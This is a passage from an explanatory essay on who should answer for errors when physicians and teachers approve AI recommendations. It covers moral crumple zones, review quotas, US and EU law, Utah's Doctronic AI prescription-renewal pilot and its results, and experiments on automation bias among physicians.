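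Harsh errors matter because current models can mark very harshly. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven models with university teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects. All seven gave lower marks on average, by between 6 and 48 points out of 100, though they used a slightly modified rubric and had no report from running the students' code. Haiku 4.5 came closest to the assistants' average mark but agreed least with them about which projects were better. Opus 5.5 marked 41 points lower but agreed most. A teacher could remove much of Opus's error by adding the same number of points to every mark, but this would barely reduce Haiku's.

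*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that AI models marked physics essays about 14 points below the human average. Showing the models five marked examples nearly closed the gap, but their marks were then more tightly bunched than the human ones. The human markers had disagreed so much that a model could match their average without telling good essays from bad. However, Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports a study with the opposite result.

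Pupils have a reason to appeal a harsh mark but not a generous one. Even pupils with a harsh mark may never appeal if they trust the teacher or believe the computer must be right.

AI suggestions can still help with written feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 354 students in a large undergraduate course received feedback that teaching assistants wrote either with or without AI suggestions. The AI-assisted feedback led to better revisions, by about as much as moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026). The assistants accepted 88% of the AI's assessments against the marking criteria and changed the rest, but these figures don't show how many of the accepted assessments were wrong.

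A newer experiment includes the comparison the Greek study lacked. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to have 3,000 teachers mark real pupils' work, a third without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot and a third with an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. Another registered experiment, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), is about how context and explanations affect teachers' use of AI-suggested marks. When last updated, both registrations listed their trials as in development.

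## The case for making employers and software makers answer too

A teacher who approves a wrong mark from software that the school chose had little control over what caused the mistake. Physicians are often in the same position. A hospital chooses the software, decides how many recommendations each physician must clear in a day, and can withdraw the tool if it performs badly. The maker knows what data it trained the model on and which errors it found in testing. The physician usually controls only the last step, but is the only one of the three whom a medical board can discipline.

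People who want employers and software makers to answer too argue that each party should answer for what it controls, and they generally would still hold the licensee responsible. If a board punishes a physician for missing an error she had no time to find, the hospital's software and workload stay the same. A penalty on the hospital or the software maker would fall on a party that can change them.

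### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who operate automated systems can instead end up protecting the technology's reputation, by taking the blame for failures they had limited control over.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and left two junior pilots to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose and put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and the stall warning was misleading. It stopped when the wings' angle to the oncoming air became extreme, because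 the computer treated the readings as invalid, and it restarted whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

American news reports focused on the pilots. In a typical report, CNN waited until the second half to mention that Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Elish connects this focus with an American aviation rule that makes the pilot in command "the final authority" on how an aircraft is operated. The rule hasn't changed for decades, while autopilots have taken over most of the flying. Medical boards that give physicians the final word on AI recommendations risk the same mismatch between responsibility and control.

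French courts have since disagreed about whether Air France and Airbus were criminally responsible for the crash. In 2023 a court acquitted both companies of manslaughter because it found no proof that their mistakes had caused the deaths. In May 2026 an appeal court convicted them and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reports that each company received the maximum fine of 225,000 euros and that both said they would appeal.

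The conviction shows that courts can hold parties other than the operator responsible, but it took almost 17 years and the fine was trivial for companies of that size. "Solely" also seems too strong for a crash in which a pilot held the nose up during a stall. Someone can believe that several parties should answer and still accept that the pilots made mistakes.

Most clinical work is less frantic than the work in that cockpit. A physician who sees a doubtful dose can usually look the drug up, so it is fairer to blame her for missing the error, provided she had time to look.

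Elish's own counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, is closer to medicine. In the 1980s it gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made the display show that the machine had not delivered a dose when it had. Technicians largely escaped blame because they could not have seen the fault, and because months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer before the press took an interest. A wrong AI recommendation, by contrast, is visible on the screen, so it is easy to say afterwards that the physician should have noticed it, even if it was one of hundreds that day.

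Elish studied public blame, mainly in American press coverage, rather than legal liability, so her cases can't show how often a licensing board or a court punishes the wrong person.

### What is the human there to do?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often require a person to take part in an automated decision without deciding what that person is for. They list nine possible roles. The person may correct errors, step in or stop the system in an emergency, give reasons that make the decision legitimate, protect the dignity of those it affects, or take the blame. The person may also stand in for human values, slow the process down, keep a job that automation would have removed, or help users deal with the system. One person often has several of these roles.

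To correct an AI's errors, a physician needs time, information and the skill to judge its output, but to take the blame for them she needs only a licence. Under its policy, FSMB expects her to do both, as well as explain the treatment and discuss it with the patient. If a hospital gives her only enough time to sign, she becomes a moral crumple zone, because she can still take the blame for errors but can no longer correct them.

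Crootof and her colleagues also describe a case in which the US Navy punished the person in charge but kept much the same equipment. In 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS John McCain unknowingly transferred steering control between stations, and the ship collided with another, killing ten sailors. The notice showing which station had control was in type so small that neither helmsman realised what had happened. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers, although it also decided to replace the touchscreen controls with physical ones.

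Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human review can even make bad software easier to adopt. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, some tell officials to use their discretion, and others demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green objects that people in most experiments are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the promise of human review reassures legislators and the public, so agencies can introduce tools that would not otherwise have been accepted.

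Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put the system into use.

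He also complains that agencies and software makers praise an algorithm for outperforming people, then point to the human reviewer when someone questions its safety. Opponents of California's AB 2575 came close to this in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition's letter to state senators. They claimed that AI could improve nearly every aspect of health care, and also that providers use it only to assist and not to make care decisions. Both claims may be true, but the opponents credit the software with the improvement and leave the clinician with the decision.

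Before an agency could use a high-stakes algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to obtain approval after public review. This suits a state school or a public hospital better than a private clinic, which could hardly hold a public consultation on every product. But a clinic could ask the maker for a trial in which clinicians used the tool when some of its recommendations were wrong. Without such evidence, the clinic is assuming that its physicians will catch the errors.

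*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a related criticism of British and European Union law. It argues that some arrangements for human review fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should account for this when assigning responsibility, to avoid creating scapegoats.

### Three hundred recommendations a day

Suppose a hospital expects one physician to approve 300 AI recommendations a day, and each takes two minutes to check properly. The checks would take her ten hours, not including time with patients.

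| Time set aside for review | Time for each of the 300 | Number she can check properly | Number left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 120 seconds | 300 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 96 seconds | 240 | 60 |
| 4 hours | 48 seconds | 120 | 180 |
| 2 hours | 24 seconds | 60 | 240 |

With two hours for review, she can spend 24 seconds on each of the 300 recommendations, or check 60 properly and sign the other 240 unread. The hospital could have worked out before setting the quota that even a conscientious reviewer would have to approve many recommendations without checking them properly.

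Two minutes is only an assumption. Renewing a stable patient's blood pressure tablets might take 20 seconds, in which case 300 renewals would take an hour and 40 minutes. A new chemotherapy dose could take far longer than two minutes. The hospital can find out by timing a sample of reviews. If the total doesn't fit the working day, it can reduce the quota or hire more physicians, which an employed physician usually can't do.

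Batch approval, or accepting a whole list with one click, makes the problem more obvious but doesn't cause it. Three hundred separate clicks, two seconds apart, are no better. A hospital might instead ask the physician to spend an hour checking the 30 riskiest recommendations and accept the other 270 together. That may be a sensible use of her time, but those 270 are then autonomous decisions, even though she signed them, and the hospital should have to justify them as such.

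California's AB 1979 sets no minimum time for a review. The enacted text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, doesn't require a separate review of each output, so a minimum time would have no individual review to apply to. A single figure would also have been hard to choose, because the law covers both simple alerts and complete treatment plans.

The law doesn't expressly address batch approval either. A hospital accused of setting an impossible quota would probably argue that the physician was free to open any recommendation she liked. It's unclear who would bring a case against a large hospital, because the law names medical boards as enforcers only for violations by physicians.

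### Duties on hospitals, schools and developers

Other laws are more specific about what organisations must do. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in certain health programmes that receive federal funds, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 503* (2025) explains. A 2024 federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this to "patient care decision support tools", including AI. A hospital that receives federal funds must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Telling physicians to use their own judgment would probably not be enough. But selling such a tool does not by itself bring a company under the rule.

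From January 2027, California's SB 503 requires both developers and the organisations that use their products to make reasonable efforts to identify clinical AI with a known or foreseeable risk of "biased impacts", meaning worse care, access or outcomes for people with a legally protected characteristic. Developers must try to reduce that risk, while hospitals and practices must monitor the systems regularly and take proportionate steps to reduce it.

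Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), developers must document only the systems identified as carrying a risk of bias. A developer that looks for such a risk and finds none doesn't have to provide documentation, so it has little incentive to look hard. A tool that recommended ten times the right dose to every patient, whatever their race or sex, might fall outside the law entirely. The section also specifies no penalty.

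The European Union's AI Act covers errors more generally. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations or professionals who use the system in their work, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

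Neither article sets a review time. But a hospital that demanded ten hours of checking in an eight-hour day would struggle to argue that it had given its physician the necessary support. The logs could show how long she had each recommendation open before approving it.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the act lists as high-risk, which include evaluating what students have learned and detecting cheating in tests. For AI in products that already need safety approval, which generally include diagnostic software, they are due to apply from 2 August 2028.

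Duties like these matter less if a company can escape a lawsuit by blaming the clinician. According to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), the bill would have stopped anyone who developed, selected or deployed clinical AI from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. The bill's April version would also have entitled clinicians to written notice about any such system their employer provided, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

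Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reasons Holland & Knight report concern its protection against retaliation, not this part. Existing California law already prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but a software maker can still try to blame the physician who relied on the program.

### Can the clinician check the reasoning?

American device law already links a maker's duties to what a clinician can check. Since 2016, some decision support has fallen outside the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers don't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must satisfy four conditions:

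- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings.
- It works with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA explains the last condition in guidance that it revised in January 2026. The maker should describe the intended use and patients, the information the software needs, how the algorithm works, the data behind it and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show the professional the patient information behind its recommendation and point out anything important that is missing. Software for urgent decisions is likely to fail this condition because a clinician wouldn't have time to review the recommendation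 independently. The FDA also relaxed its earlier preference for a list of options. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Software that fails the test can still reach the market, but it counts as a device, and its maker may have to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. This division of labour is sensible because the maker answers to a regulator when the clinician can't check the software's reasoning.

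But the test concerns the tool's design and the maker's intent, not how hospitals use it. A tool that explains its recommendations well can pass and then go to a hospital that sends one physician 300 recommendations a day. Green's criticism applies here too, since the FDA doesn't scrutinize the software because a human is supposed to. And if the software is a black box, a physician who works out the dose herself repeats the task without reviewing the basis of the recommendation.

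### The boards' reply

Medical boards can reply that they have power only over licensees. If a board excused a physician because her hospital was also at fault, it couldn't discipline the hospital, and nobody might be held responsible for the patient's harm. Blame can also disappear when too many people share it. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on this "problem of many hands". So many programmers and executives had worked on the Therac-25 that it was hard to tell which of them was responsible. A rule that always holds the physician responsible avoids this problem, even if it is sometimes unfair to her.

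The argument about jurisdiction is weaker outside medicine. Pharmacy boards generally license pharmacies as well as pharmacists, and NABP's model act makes the owner and the pharmacist-in-charge jointly responsible for compliance. Many engineering boards license firms too. A different agency usually licenses hospitals, and it could act on an impossible quota even though the medical board cannot. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and clinical social workers, supported AB 1979, so not all boards oppose duties on organisations. Software makers need no professional licence, so any duty on them has to come from device law, consumer law or the courts.

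Joint responsibility can prevent blame from disappearing if each party has a separate duty rather than a share of one duty, because then none can escape by proving that the others were also at fault. Suppose the software's 217th recommendation of the day is for 50 milligrams when the patient needs 5, and the physician signs it unread. The hospital would be responsible for setting a quota that left no time to check. The software maker would be responsible if it had failed to test for such errors or had concealed them. The physician would be responsible for signing an order she had not read, though her penalty should be lighter if she had told the hospital that the quota was impossible.

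Making hospitals and software makers answer too has drawbacks. Several agencies might investigate the same error, take years over it and reach different conclusions. A physician who expects the hospital to share the penalty might also check the AI's recommendations less carefully. And the hospital and the software maker hold most of the evidence, including logs of how many recommendations the physician had to clear and how long she spent on each. A medical board could ask for those figures in every case involving AI and send them to the agency that licenses the hospital.

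## The case for letting AI make some licensed decisions alone

A hospital that sends one physician 300 AI recommendations a day could give her more time to check them or stop asking her to check the easy ones. People who prefer the second option argue that a licensee's review costs money and delays treatment, and that for some decisions it prevents too little harm to justify the expense or the delay. Their usual example is renewing a prescription for a patient whose illness is stable. A licensed prescriber has already chosen the drug and the dose, so the main question left is whether anything has changed.

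Utah is testing the idea with Doctronic, a company whose AI began processing prescription renewals there in January 2026. At first, a physician approves each one. Under the company's agreement with the state, the AI could later send renewals to a pharmacy before a physician sees them.

### Patients who run out of medicine

Renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Patients often learn at the pharmacy that a prescription has expired, and the pharmacist then has to contact the prescriber's office. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The shortage may get worse. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers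 to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) sets out the case in more detail. It cites estimates that failure to take prescribed medicine is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100–300 billion. Those figures cover every reason for missing a dose, including forgetting it. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. Taken at face value, that would be about 37,500 deaths a year. But his examples of friction include patients who can't afford the drug, and a faster renewal does little for them.

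A better argument is that software that asks every patient about side effects might well be more careful than the current renewal process. A covering clinician often approves renewals from a queue, with limited attention to recent tests. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation. However, the AI office acknowledges that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited, so nobody knows how careful the software would have to be to match them.

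The office also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness. A dose can stop being right when a patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood change, and text messages don't reliably reveal those changes. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the observation that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, while Doctronic's system can't.

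Requiring access to the patient's health record would be one remedy, but it would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and these adults are less likely to have a recent record to share. The office instead recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why. This keeps the service open to patients without records, but the AI will have the least information about some of the patients who need it most.

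### How a renewal works

The details are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the heading includes the word "draft", all three parties had signed the agreement by 24 October 2025.

Suppose a woman wants to renew her lisinopril. She opens a free account, proves her identity and uploads a photo of the bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, matches her name, and checks Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for anything more recent. If her dose has changed, the software sends the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the appropriate tests. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a physician.

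The AI may not start a drug or change a dose. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The AI office's memorandum says the list also excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, but this is doubtful because the same memorandum proposes laboratory checks for two drugs on the list. It proposes a blood test before or soon after the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and current laboratory results before the release of apixaban, a blood thinner.

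### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions?

The signed agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Who is in it | What physicians review | When the renewal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Every decision | After the review |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision | Before the review |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Before any review |

Phase 1 is decision support. In phases 2 and 3, the AI would make most decisions on its own, though a physician's name would still appear on each prescription.

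The agreement as signed set the first threshold at 250 patients, with all the drugs taken together. The state has since changed the rule, and each medication group now advances separately once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives the threshold as 250 renewals in each drug class, which is wrong about the original agreement but close to the present rule.

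To move to Phase 2, Doctronic must reach the number and get the AI office's approval. The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum rate.

The pilot was still in Phase 1 in August 2026, seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. But Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertises authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", which the agreement would allow only later. The agreement's first 12 months ran out on 24 October. Doctronic could ask for an extension, and the state's FAQ that month still described any continuation as a decision for the office to make. Whether the pilot is running in December 2026 depends on that decision. Nothing the office had published by then showed that any group of drugs had left Phase 1.

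### Whom the state agreed not to discipline

Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, which issues professional licences and disciplines their holders, won't act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice if the company keeps to the agreement. It also relaxed parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, although Doctronic promised to log every decision.

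The third concession protects the physician named on the prescription. The division won't enforce its rules on unlawful or unprofessional conduct against her "solely" for being the named prescriber, provided she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. She probably doesn't qualify in Phase 1, because she also reviews the renewals. Once the AI sends renewals by itself, she would no longer risk her licence over its decision to send them.

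This is fair to the physician, who would otherwise be blamed for decisions she never saw. But it is hard to reconcile with the state's FAQ, which tells patients that licensed professionals are responsible for what the tool does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". A patient who sees a physician's name on the label will probably assume that the physician can lose her licence over a careless renewal.

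Patients can still sue, because the agreement preserves every legal remedy for people the AI harms. It also requires Doctronic to cover any claims against the AI office or the licensing division. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the AI office proposed deleting the first clause and exempting renewals from the cap, because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment. The office's FAQ now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. They must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, which the October 2025 agreement did not require.

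In Phase 3, a patient could sue the company and complain to an agency, but might have no professional to report. Utah's AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the company loses its protection. Medical boards have no such power over software.

### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot's first five months (summarised by Fierce Healthcare). The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Acting alone, the AI would have made 6 or 7 renewals per 100 requests that a physician disagreed with (9% of 72).

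Those 6 or 7 were not necessarily mistakes. The first physician had asked for more information, and a second physician then looked at the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate, so neither accepted it in about 2 of every 100 requests.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the AI's score. If the second physician had also reviewed the other 91% of cases, they would probably have found some renewals that the first had approved too easily.

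The AI declined the remaining 28 cases, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals, or about 9 per 100 requests, overly cautious. These errors are less dangerous, but they matter to the access argument because the patients still had to wait for a physician. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. A more permissive system might also approve more renewals that it shouldn't, and the old results wouldn't show how many. Wisconsin makes hospital pharmacies retest their verification machines after a software upgrade, but Doctronic's agreement has no such requirement.

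An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, lists ratings of how serious the disagreements were, from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale. The ratings came from Doctronic's own analyses and covered roughly the first three months, so they may not include every disagreement in the five-month figures. Doctronic's physicians had also done the reviewing. By August the state had begun an independent review.

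The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages, because it had left most of those measurements to later phases. Without data on whether patients missed fewer doses, Utah can't yet weigh the pilot's risks against the benefit meant to justify them.

### What 250 clean cases can prove

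Suppose 250 renewals pass without serious harm. If each renewal independently has a chance *p* of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. The record therefore rules out rates above about 1.2% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of cases, gives nearly the same answer.

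| Renewals with no serious harm | Highest rate not ruled out | Serious harms in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate could be far below these limits, or zero. But 250 clean cases can't rule out a rate of 1.2%, which would be alarming for a blood pressure pill that millions of people take. Completing Phase 2 as well would bring the total to 1,250 patients, and the limit would still be about 0.25%.

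Even this overstates what Phase 1 showed about the AI, because a physician checked each renewal before it went out. If she stopped a dangerous one, no harm was recorded. The absence of harm is therefore evidence about the AI and the physician together, but little evidence about the AI alone. The state could instead count the serious errors among the AI's recommendations, including those the physician stopped. If reviewers found none in 250, the same limit of 1.2% would apply to serious errors, provided the reviewers would have noticed them. Some harms also develop too slowly to appear in a few months of monitoring, such as damage from a drug that a patient's kidneys no longer clear properly.

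The mix of drugs also matters. Under the original threshold, 240 of the 250 patients might have renewed statins and other familiar pills, and only 10 a blood thinner. Ten cases without serious harm can't rule out a serious-harm rate of about 26%. Utah's decision to count 250 prescriptions within each medication group is therefore an improvement, although a rare and risky drug could still account for only a few of the prescriptions in its group.

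This doesn't show that the AI is more dangerous than a hurried clinician, because no comparable count exists for the renewals that clinicians approve from a queue. Some of Doctronic's patients might also have had no renewal without the AI.

### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system went live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that each refill requires a new assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told a meeting in March that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*.

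The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), pointed out that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the board's role is advisory. The state also objected that the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting. Its main argument for continuing was that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every refill.

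That was a good answer in April, but it defends a system in which a human has the final word, so it won't apply in Phase 2, which worried the board most. The board's argument is also weak because it describes how carefully physicians should renew prescriptions, while the state's point about queues is that many don't take that care.

The two sides have since set up a joint working group. The state has removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, which is in a headache remedy. In May, the office also proposed tighter rules for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone. Its FAQ doesn't list these rules among its changes to the contract, though the office can impose safeguards without amending the contract.

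Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, was more sympathetic than the board. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she wrote that the pilot had meaningful safeguards and might be a promising model for improving access. But she objected that the evidence before launch was limited, because Doctronic's proposal relied on its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, which are a different task from renewing long-term medicines. She also worried about losing a useful contact with patients, since physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to call them in and check on other problems. Her criticism that nobody had planned an independent evaluation or publication of Doctronic's results is now somewhat weaker, because the state has since begun an evaluation and published the results.

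Federal law is another difficulty, because a state can't waive it. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor who also has a medical degree, told KUER that an AI prescriber meets the definition of a medical device but that the FDA has signalled a hands-off approach. Software that renews prescriptions without a professional reviewing the basis for each one seems to fail the conditions that exempt decision-support software from device regulation.

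### The dispute reaches FSMB

On 30 July Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations asked FSMB to press state boards to oppose AI renewal systems until regulators had reviewed their legality and safety. They proposed five principles:

- A licensed clinician should meaningfully review each patient's circumstances and remain accountable for the prescription.
- Boards should require records showing when clinicians override or reject the AI.
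- Patients should know when AI is involved and how far a physician has reviewed its work.
- Companies should preserve enough information for an investigation.
- Boards should coordinate with federal regulators where the software may be a medical device.

The first principle would rule out Phases 2 and 3 however good the evidence became, although the letter asks for opposition only "pending further review". The organisations also warn that physicians under pressure may approve the AI's decisions without checking them. Supporters of AI autonomy can use that warning too, since such approval adds cost without making care safer. The second principle is meant to prevent unchecked approval, but an investigator who finds few overrides can't tell whether the AI was excellent or the physician wasn't reading its output.

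The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) has asked a workgroup for a comprehensive report and for recommendations or model guidelines, with particular emphasis on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a physician. The workgroup will examine state sandboxes, services sold directly to patients, and AI built into hospital systems. It must also consider what standard of care should apply to an AI tool. FSMB's 2024 policy could mostly avoid that question because it held the physician to the existing standard. The announcement of the workgroup gave no date for the report.

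### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has gone beyond renewals. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three pilots that the state announced on 5 October. August AI will handle refills, and Expect Fitness will plan exercises for pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's AI will assess acne and write patients' first prescriptions for it.

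In Nolla's pilot, no physician has already made the important decision, so the case for it is that the AI's mistakes are unlikely to do much harm. The AI may choose from only eight creams and gels, and the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The app costs about $5 a month, plus about $50 a month for custom-mixed medicine, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

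Physicians will review prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before release, and those for the next 400 each week after release. They will then check at least 10% each month. A clean record in 100 cases can't exclude a harm rate of 3%, which would be tolerable for a rash but not for a haemorrhage.

The state has also been stricter with Nolla than it was with Doctronic. Nolla's AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time before it can move to the second stage, and must not have missed any rule that should have stopped a prescription. Doctronic's 91% would fall short, though its 97% after second reviews would pass. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

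John Whyte of the AMA still opposes AI practising medicine alone. He said such systems would have to meet the same high standards as people, and that he doesn't think they can.

### Should AI have its own licence?

Utah's agreements already resemble licences. Each one names a company, lists what its software may do and begins with supervised practice, and the state can withdraw the agreement. A true licence would last longer and require every applicant to pass the same published tests, so companies wouldn't have to negotiate their own terms. The AMA's delegates wanted this idea studied.

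The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a federal bill that Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced that January, would remove one obstacle by letting an AI count as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs. The FDA would have to approve, clear or authorise the software, and the state would have to authorise it by statute. States could therefore keep requiring a physician to write every prescription. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

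If an AI held a licence, regulators could suspend it when the AI performed badly. But suspending one physician affects only her own patients, who can usually find another doctor. A faulty software update could repeat the same error in thousands of prescription renewals before anyone noticed, and suspending the software would stop the correct renewals too. A state that licensed such a system would need a plan for patients whose prescriptions expired during a suspension in a county with few doctors.

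## Do professionals notice when the AI is wrong?

In Utah, reviewing physicians disagreed with 9% of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended, so they were evidently reading at least some of them. The pilot could not show how many bad renewals they missed, because nobody had independently established which ones were wrong. Experimenters can measure this by giving clinicians advice that the experimenters already know is wrong. Requiring a physician to decide protects patients only if the physician catches such advice, so these experiments test the main argument for giving physicians the final say.

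### Physicians who received wrong advice on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on large language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. The researchers offered half the physicians sound recommendations, and for the other half they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

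Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on scores in the three error-free cases, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

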